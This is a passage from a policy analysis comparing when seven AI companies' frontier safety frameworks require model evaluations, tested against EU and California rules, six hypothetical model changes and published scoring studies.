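| The basis for accepting the risks "has materially changed" | The justification "has been materially undermined" | Almost nothing |

The bigger change is in the response to these events. Under the Code, signatories "will" carry out a full assessment after events that undermine the justification. Under xAI's framework, xAI "may" conduct "smaller-scale model evaluations" after the same kinds of events. xAI took its list of events from Measure 7.6, but the term "trigger points" and the lighter evaluations come from Measure 1.2. It also made the evaluations optional, which neither measure does.

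xAI also repeats, almost word for word, the promise in Measure 4.2 to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable. Under the Code, a company that finds the risks unacceptable "will" conduct another round of risk identification and analysis, but xAI lists that round among the things it "may" do.

xAI's yearly full assessment is also less frequent than the reports the Code calls for. If xAI sent the AI Office a report on Grok 4.5 at its launch on 8 July 2026, the next would be due by 8 January 2027, unless an exemption applied or xAI had updated the report in the meantime. xAI's framework would allow it to wait until summer 2027. The Code's twelve-month limit, in Measure 1.3, applies to the interval between reviews of the framework itself.

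xAI hasn't escaped these duties by softening the words. It signed the chapter, so the AI Office can expect it to follow the Code whatever its framework permits. The Code also lets companies publish a summary while giving the AI Office the unredacted text, and xAI may have justified its trigger points there. But a reader of the public framework would conclude that xAI can release an updated Grok without new tests, and for a material update sold in the EU the Code doesn't allow that.

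xAI could have followed the Code without this confusion. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the chapter, calls for specific trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations, during development and after release.

### Microsoft's fine-tuning rule beside the guidelines

Microsoft took its one-third rule from the Commission's guidelines, along with its fallback for base models whose compute is unknown. The Commission uses the one-third rule to decide who is responsible for a model, while Microsoft uses it to decide when to test one.

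This matters because the Commission chose the fraction to mark the point beyond which the original developer could no longer be expected to foresee the change in risk, not to detect a dangerous gain in ability. Under the guidelines, someone is responsible for the model whether or not a modification reaches that point. If Microsoft fine-tunes another company's model with a fifth of the original compute, the original developer keeps its duties as the provider. But Microsoft's own screening rule doesn't apply, even if Microsoft trained the model on hacking tasks. The Commission expected that few modifications would reach the line at present and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The fraction may be a sensible way to divide legal duties, but it is a poor safeguard when used as a trigger because it seldom takes effect.

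Microsoft also applies the fraction to its own models, although under the guidelines a developer's later work on its own model never falls outside the Act for being too small. The difference is slight for the Microsoft models that the Act covers, because the company's regular screening includes them anyway.

Microsoft follows the Code's lighter evaluations fairly well, since it screens models at stages of development and at a fixed interval, as Measure 1.2 suggests. Its full assessments match the Code less closely. Microsoft cites the Code in its change log as one reason for its 2026 revision, but in that revision it stopped repeating full assessments every six months, the interval that Measure 7.6 sets for updated reports on a company's most capable models. Microsoft may be able to reconcile the two by reusing earlier test results that remain valid, but its framework doesn't explain how.

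### Meta outside the Code

Meta is still bound by the AI Act even though it refused to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies outside the Code must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines list these explanations among the documents that companies submit to the AI Office. Companies outside the Code can also expect more requests for information, including about changes to their models. Meta's public framework may therefore be only part of what it has told the Commission.

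The public text reflects California law more than EU law. Meta's compute threshold and its phrase "new or substantially modified" both match the California law, which took effect three months before Meta published version 2. Meta's list of circumstances that call for a new preparedness report also addresses California's requirement that developers explain what counts as a substantial modification. If Meta trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it in Europe, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but Meta's framework covers it only if it meets the test for dangerous abilities.

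Meta's decision not to sign the Code probably explains some of the gaps in its framework. Meta doesn't track harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, while xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind all do. Meta also has no six-month rule of any kind. But Amazon's 2025 framework doesn't cover manipulation or loss of control as a danger in its own right either, even though Amazon signed the full Code. Amazon published the framework before the Code existed, which excuses the original omission but not a failure to update the framework since.

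Signing the Code explains even less about the timing of tests. Neither xAI nor Microsoft promises a full assessment every six months in its public framework, although both signed the chapter that calls for one. Meta's rules on updates are in some ways closer to Measure 7.6 than xAI's are, because Meta names tools and scaffolding and promises that it "will" update a report when circumstances change materially. Meta's rules differ most from the Code in letting small changes inherit a rating without any check, whereas the Code requires continuing evaluation. Meta might have written that rule even as a signatory, since xAI's optional tests leave much the same gap.

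### What a framework adds to the legal minimum

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. The Code already commits signatories to test models sold in the EU before release and after a material change, so their frameworks no longer need to establish this. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

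The Code calls for each company's framework to define its own trigger points, and California's law calls for it to explain when a change is substantial. If the framework's only answer is "major", "material" or "as appropriate", the legal rule remains about as vague as before. Amazon's public framework is the clearest example, since it defines neither "major" nor "meaningfully". If Amazon has trained a model above California's threshold, that text alone is unlikely to satisfy the law.

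California also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is a gain for anyone worried that companies will ignore their own rules. It also makes precise promises riskier. If xAI promised to evaluate every update and missed one, it could face a penalty, but it would not breach its framework by skipping a test it said it "may" run. xAI published its optional list six months after California's law took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but every company now has an incentive to avoid precise promises.

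Frameworks are most useful where the law doesn't apply. The EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the European market. The guidelines extend that to some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service the company sells, but a model used only by the company's researchers would probably not be covered. Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis within 30 days of identifying a riskier internal model, and OpenAI's review of models before staff use them, cover part of this gap. Frameworks can also cover models below the law's compute thresholds. Microsoft's did until 2026, when it decided to match its scope to the law, so its framework no longer goes beyond the legal minimum for small, efficient models.

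## Six model changes tested against every framework

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, assesses it in full and sells the public access to it. The model is above the compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law, so its size doesn't exclude it from any of the seven frameworks. One of six things then happens:

1. The company trains a successor from scratch with 6 × 10^26 FLOP.
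2. It spends 10^25 FLOP on more reinforcement learning, and the model's coding and biology scores rise sharply.
3. It keeps the same weights but adds web browsing, code execution and an agent loop.
4. It lets anyone download the weights.
5. It uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune another company's model, whose training compute is unknown.
6. Twelve months pass and it changes nothing.

The newest known versions of the frameworks date from 2026, except OpenAI's framework and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which date from 2025. In the tables, "required" means that a firmly worded clause plainly covers the event. "Judgement" means that a clause could cover the event, but the company decides whether the clause applies or whether to act on it. "Not mentioned" means that no clause links the event to an assessment. Screening assessments count as assessments. Fixed schedules count only in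 the sixth case, because they run whether or not the company changes anything.

| Company | 1. Successor | 2. Reinforcement learning update | 3. New tools, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Required: evaluations before deploying new frontier models | Judgement: is the update "major", and could it "meaningfully" raise ability? | Judgement: do tools enhance "underlying capabilities"? |
| Microsoft | Required: screening before deployment | Required: screening "after post-training" | Judgement: "material changes" to the risk profile |
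| Meta | Required: risk assessment before deployment | Judgement: do changes "materially increase capabilities"? | Judgement: tools are named, but the gain must be material |
| xAI | Required: evaluation is "a precondition for release" | Judgement: "may" test when it releases an updated model | Judgement: "may" test if integrations "materially increase risk" |
| Anthropic | Judgement: "significantly more capable" | Judgement: "significantly more capable" | Judgement: "significantly more capable" |
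| OpenAI | Required: covers every frontier model it plans to release | Judgement: "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold | Judgement: do new features make an earlier report out of date? |
| Google DeepMind | Required: full assessment before first external release | Required: check of general abilities after post-training | Not mentioned: the check follows training |

| Company | 4. Downloadable weights | 5. Fine-tuning an outside model | 6. A year without changes |
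|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not mentioned: no rule on access | Not mentioned: covers models Amazon develops | Not mentioned: "ongoing" testing, but no interval |
| Microsoft | Required: new full assessment once people can fine-tune the model | Required: screening above a third of 10^25 FLOP | Required: screening every six months |
| Meta | Required: updated report on a move from closed to open | Judgement: is the result likely to be more capable in a dangerous area? | Judgement: safeguards "may be re-evaluated periodically" |
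| xAI | Judgement: "may" test if its basis for accepting the risks has changed | Not mentioned: covers xAI's own models | Required: full assessment every year |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned: no rule on access | Not mentioned: no rule on outside models | Required: Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Judgement: published weights are named, if an earlier report no longer applies | Not mentioned: no rule on outside models | Not mentioned: no interval |
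| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned: rules cover first releases and later versions | Not mentioned: no rule on outside models | Not mentioned: no interval for ordinary models |

Of the 42 results, fourteen are "required", sixteen are "judgement" and twelve are "not mentioned". Five of the "required" results (four for Microsoft and one for Google DeepMind) involve only a screening assessment or a similar check. A few results depend on how strictly one reads the text. For example, a strict reading of xAI's precondition for release would also require testing the reinforcement learning update.

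### The successor and the update

Anthropic is the only company not clearly required to assess the successor at release. That makes little difference here, because a successor with three times the training compute would almost certainly count as significantly more capable.

The companies differ much more on the update. It adds only 5% to the model's training compute, so rules that count operations miss it. Meta's total would rise from 2 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is hardly a "substantial" increase. The update uses less than a sixth of the 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP that Microsoft's one-third rule would allow. The old compute multiples would also have missed it, unless researchers credited the new training with a very large efficiency gain.

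Microsoft and Google DeepMind catch the update because they check a model after post-training, however much training was involved. The results then determine whether a full assessment follows. Microsoft's screening measures software engineering directly but biology only as part of scientific reasoning. It may also include more specific questions, because Microsoft says the screening draws on risk models that identify the technical bottlenecks an attacker would face. Google DeepMind would probably have to do a full assessment. A sharp rise in biology scores meets its first condition, and it would be hard to argue that the rise couldn't undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks.

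Whether OpenAI must test the updated model depends on the model's existing rating. If the model was just below the High threshold for biology, a sharp gain gives it a plausible chance of crossing, so OpenAI must test it. If OpenAI had already rated it High and written a Safeguards Report, the update might need no new assessment. OpenAI could therefore have a firmer duty to test the less dangerous of two models after the same update.

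### New tools on the same weights

None of the four frameworks clearly requires a company to assess its model after adding browsing, code execution and an agent loop, although this may be the most common of the six changes. Meta's comes closest, because it lists such tools among the reasons for a new report. xAI tests the model only if it decides that the integration materially increases risk and that it wants to run an evaluation.

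OpenAI may have a firmer rule outside its Preparedness Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, an OpenAI document on legal compliance requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. It is unclear whether "updates" means new tests or only a revised report.

A company could reasonably reply that it doesn't need to test again if the first assessment already included the tools. Microsoft's testers are supposed to connect a model to whichever tools bring out the most ability, so a thorough full assessment might remain valid after Microsoft launches an agent product. Meta promises only to test with the tools available "for the proposed deployment scenario". If Meta first released the invented model as a plain chat service, the model's rating wouldn't cover an agent that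 can run code. Even Microsoft's assessment would become less useful as better agent loops appeared, because its testers could use only the tools that existed when they ran it.

Many of these clauses rely on judgement, so a company could wrongly decide that a change is too small to trigger an evaluation. The next table shows the longest it could then wait before its next compulsory check.

| Company | After the reinforcement learning update | After adding tools |
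|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No wait: it screens the update before release | Six months, until the next screening |
| Google DeepMind | No wait: it checks the update after training | No limit |
| Anthropic | Almost seven months, until the next Risk Report | Almost seven months, until the next Risk Report |
| xAI | A year, until the next full assessment | A year, until the next full assessment |
| Amazon, Meta, OpenAI | No limit | No limit |

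Anthropic's policy looks weak in the first three cases because all three depend on the same undefined phrase. But its reports cover every public model on a fixed schedule, so a mistake would last months at most. Meta's clauses are more specific, but a mistake under its framework could last indefinitely.

### Downloadable weights

A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it should assess the model before publishing them. Microsoft's rule suits this case well because one of its two examples of a material change is "the ability to fine-tune the model", which anyone with the weights has. But if paying customers could already fine-tune the model, Microsoft would have to judge whether publishing the weights was a further material change. The rule also applies only to a model that has already had a full assessment, as the invented model has.

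Meta names this exact change but promises only to update its report "promptly", which could mean after the release. However, Meta records at the start of a project which of five kinds of deployment it plans, from internal use to open release, and it assesses the remaining risk before deployment. This implies that Meta must reassess that risk before it publishes weights it had planned to keep closed.

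For xAI, publishing the weights would remove most of the safeguards that its framework describes. The three it lists are training the model to refuse harmful requests, system prompts that enforce its refusal policy, and filters that check queries about CBRN weapons. The prompts and filters work only on copies that xAI runs itself. The company could also no longer limit the model's full abilities to trusted parties, another measure the framework mentions. xAI's basis for accepting the risks would plainly have changed, yet the framework would still allow a new evaluation without requiring one.

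OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes publishing a model's weights, but only if doing so makes an earlier report out of date. Publication would clearly make a Safeguards Report out of date if the report relied on monitoring users. The effect is less clear for a model rated below High. OpenAI already tests a version that almost never refuses, which resembles what an attacker could make from the weights, so it could argue that its capability results still hold.

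Amazon has no rule for publishing the weights of a model that it previously sold only through its cloud. This gap matters more now that Amazon has published Ergo's weights. The rule on first releases covered Ergo because it was a new model.

### Fine-tuning an outside model

Only Microsoft has a firm rule for this case. When the base model's compute is unknown, as it is here, Microsoft assumes 10^25 FLOP, which puts the limit at about 3.3 × 10^24. The fine-tuning run uses 4 × 10^24, so Microsoft must screen the model.

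If the developer then reveals that the base model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit rises to 6.7 × 10^25 and the same run no longer needs screening. Microsoft would therefore have less reason to test the model after learning that it was larger, and probably more capable, than it had assumed. Microsoft could avoid this by treating its default limit as a maximum, so that 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning always required screening.

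Meta can't calculate the fine-tuned model's total compute without the missing figure, so it would have to rely on its other criterion, whether the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. The other five companies have no rule for outside models, which is understandable while they build mainly on their own models. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap by making a company responsible for a model it modifies heavily enough.

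### A year without changes

Stelling and colleagues give good reasons to reassess a model that hasn't changed. Its safeguards may not work as expected, and attackers may find better scaffolding or new methods. The EU's Code of Practice exempts unchanged models from its six-monthly reports, so Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI promise more on this point than the Code requires.

Their three duties would reveal different things. Microsoft would screen the model twice, but the same weights should get much the same scores on the same benchmarks. Because the screening looks for frontier capabilities, the model would stand out less each time as its rivals improved. The screening would be useful mainly if testers gave the model newer tools.

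xAI would do one full assessment, which is the most informative of the three for an unchanged model. It would include new incident records, expert interviews and monitoring of public forums, which could reveal a danger that a repeat of the original tests would miss. If the yearly deadline applies to the company and not to each model, though, xAI could spend the assessment on a newer Grok.

Anthropic would publish two to four Risk Reports. Each would have to explain why the benefits still justified the risks, but Anthropic could rely on old test results. That is reasonable if Anthropic considers what has changed outside the company, and readers could at least see whether it had done so.

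OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon would have no fixed date for reviewing the model again. Meta says it may re-evaluate safeguards periodically as risks and industry practices evolve, which allows a review but does not require one.

### The 2025 scoring study

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues examined the broader question of how closely the frameworks match risk management in established high-risk industries. They took 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts those industries' standards to AI and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

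They scored each of the twelve frameworks on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, which gave 780 scores. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency. Discretionary wording such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational, so low scores don't mean a company falls short of normal practice in AI.

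The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, while Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

Risk analysis and evaluation had a median of 17%, and the researchers call it the weakest area across the industry. It covers how much risk a company will accept, which measurements show that a model has become too dangerous, and how strong the safeguards must then be. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, or set a strict measurable target for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Even a prompt and thorough test may therefore not lead to a clear decision, which limits what a trigger can achieve.

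The study also reports that a framework combining the best practice on every criterion would score 28% on risk analysis (30% in some passages). This figure appears too low, because it is the same as OpenAI's own score. The study's detailed table gives best combined scores of 23% for setting a risk tolerance (weighted 35%) and 48% for putting it into practice (weighted 65%), which together make about 39%. Correcting the figure would also raise the best combined score over all four areas from 51% to about 54%. Companies could therefore improve their risk analysis more by copying one another than the 28% suggests.

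One criterion directly addresses how often a company evaluates its models. The table shows each company's score and any later changes to the text of its framework.

| Company | Evaluation frequency | Later change to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | Replaced its compute multiple and six-month interval with regular Risk Reports |
| Naver | 90% | Dropped its three-month interval and sixfold multiple |
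| Microsoft | 75% | Ended six-monthly full assessments, kept six-monthly screening |
| G42 | 50% | None known |
| Magic | 50% | None known |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Added a second condition for reassessing later versions |
| Meta | 0% | Listed reasons for a new report, but set no interval |
| xAI | 0% | Added a yearly full assessment |
| OpenAI | 0% | None known |
| Amazon | 0% | None known |
| NVIDIA | 0% | None known |
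| Cohere | 0% | None known |

The three companies with the highest scores have all since removed at least part of the wording that earned those scores. xAI, which scored zero, now has one of the firmest intervals. Scoring the frameworks again would probably narrow the gap between the companies, partly because the leaders would score lower.

G42's 50% probably reflects its promise, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, to give senior executives detailed evaluation results at least once every six months. The figure may otherwise be surprising, because G42 promises evaluations only "throughout the model lifecycle".

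The criterion gives credit for a regular schedule, so it mainly measures the sixth case, a year without changes. Amazon scores 0% despite a firm promise to evaluate new frontier models before release, and OpenAI scores 0% despite its detailed list of covered deployments. The overall score shows almost nothing about when a company will test its models, because this criterion makes up only 1.25% of it. The criterion counts for 25% of a group that is 40% of a section, which is half of one of the four areas (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). If Anthropic had scored 0% for evaluation frequency, its overall score would have fallen by only about one point.

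### The Future of Life Institute's index

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a wider scope. Its 2025 edition covered companies' frameworks and what they had published about their models. It rated eight companies, including five of the seven in the tables, but not Amazon or Microsoft.

One entry related to timing is whether a company ran its final safety tests for biological and chemical risks on the same version of the model that it released. The Institute recorded this for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, but not for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4. Google DeepMind and Meta may have tested the released version without saying so.

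This is worth checking because a company can test a model before release and still release a version it hasn't tested. If it tests an early version in March, continues reinforcement learning until May and releases the result, the public gets a model like the one in the second case, but the company hasn't assessed the update. A framework that commits the company only to testing "before deployment" may not rule this out.

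But the entry doesn't show whether xAI finished testing the right version before the launch. The Institute's source for Grok 4 is a model card dated 20 August 2025, and xAI released the model in July.

The Future of Life Institute also compared the five companies' frameworks with the part of the EU's Code of Practice that calls for clear and measurable risk thresholds. The comparison had no criterion for how often companies should test. The institute pointed out that xAI had not linked its two numerical limits (one on restricted biology and chemistry questions, one on dishonesty) to particular threat scenarios or safeguards. xAI could have measured both rates every week without knowing which safeguards to add if either got worse. Of the five frameworks compared, only OpenAI's is still the newest known version.

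The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

These results match the tables poorly. OpenAI has only one "required" result out of six, but the Institute gave it credit for the tests it runs. xAI has two, and its new yearly deadline took effect on 30 June, shortly before the index came out in July. The Institute may have finished its review too early to consider the deadline, but a promise to test within a year is weak evidence of how well a company tests now anyway.

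### Scores and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework's score can mislead because a company may do more or less than it promises. They also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could therefore score well for defining a capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lacked independence.

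Amazon did more testing than its framework promises. It scored 0% for evaluation frequency, yet its tests of Nova 2.0 Lite went well beyond quick benchmarks. Krishna and colleagues describe, for example, a set of images of 105 chemicals, some deliberately noisy, with prompts written by experts to find where the model would stop helping. Amazon's framework does not specifically call for this kind of test. Anthropic is a milder example of a company doing less than it promised. It scored 100% for a policy with a fixed schedule, although it had overrun an earlier, shorter interval by three days.

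Stelling and colleagues partly answer the objection that they ignore good work companies don't disclose. They chose practices that they think companies should document publicly. Companies may worry that detailed promises expose them to legal liability, but the researchers see that exposure as the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. This argument is persuasive for a study of commitments, but it doesn't make a low score evidence that a company tests too little.

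The tables of the six cases have the same limitation. Two events in 2026 closely resembled cases marked "judgement", and in both the company did some testing. Meta added a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work together, and published a report based on a subset of its earlier tests. xAI released Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of its previous model, and published test results the same day. A reader could not have predicted from either table how thorough the tests would be.

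Such examples also give a flattering picture, because companies usually publish a document when they decide to test but nothing when they decide not to. Counting published reports or scoring frameworks can't show how often companies decide not to test.

An outside audit could show how a company reached its decision, if the auditor had access to internal records. In the 2025 texts that Stelling and colleagues scored, G42 promised a yearly external audit of its compliance. Anthropic promised a roughly yearly review, limited to whether staff had followed the procedures. Microsoft's framework was subject to internal audit, but it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risk judgements. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10% for external audit. For most of the "judgement" results in the tables, nobody outside the company has a standing right to see how it decided.
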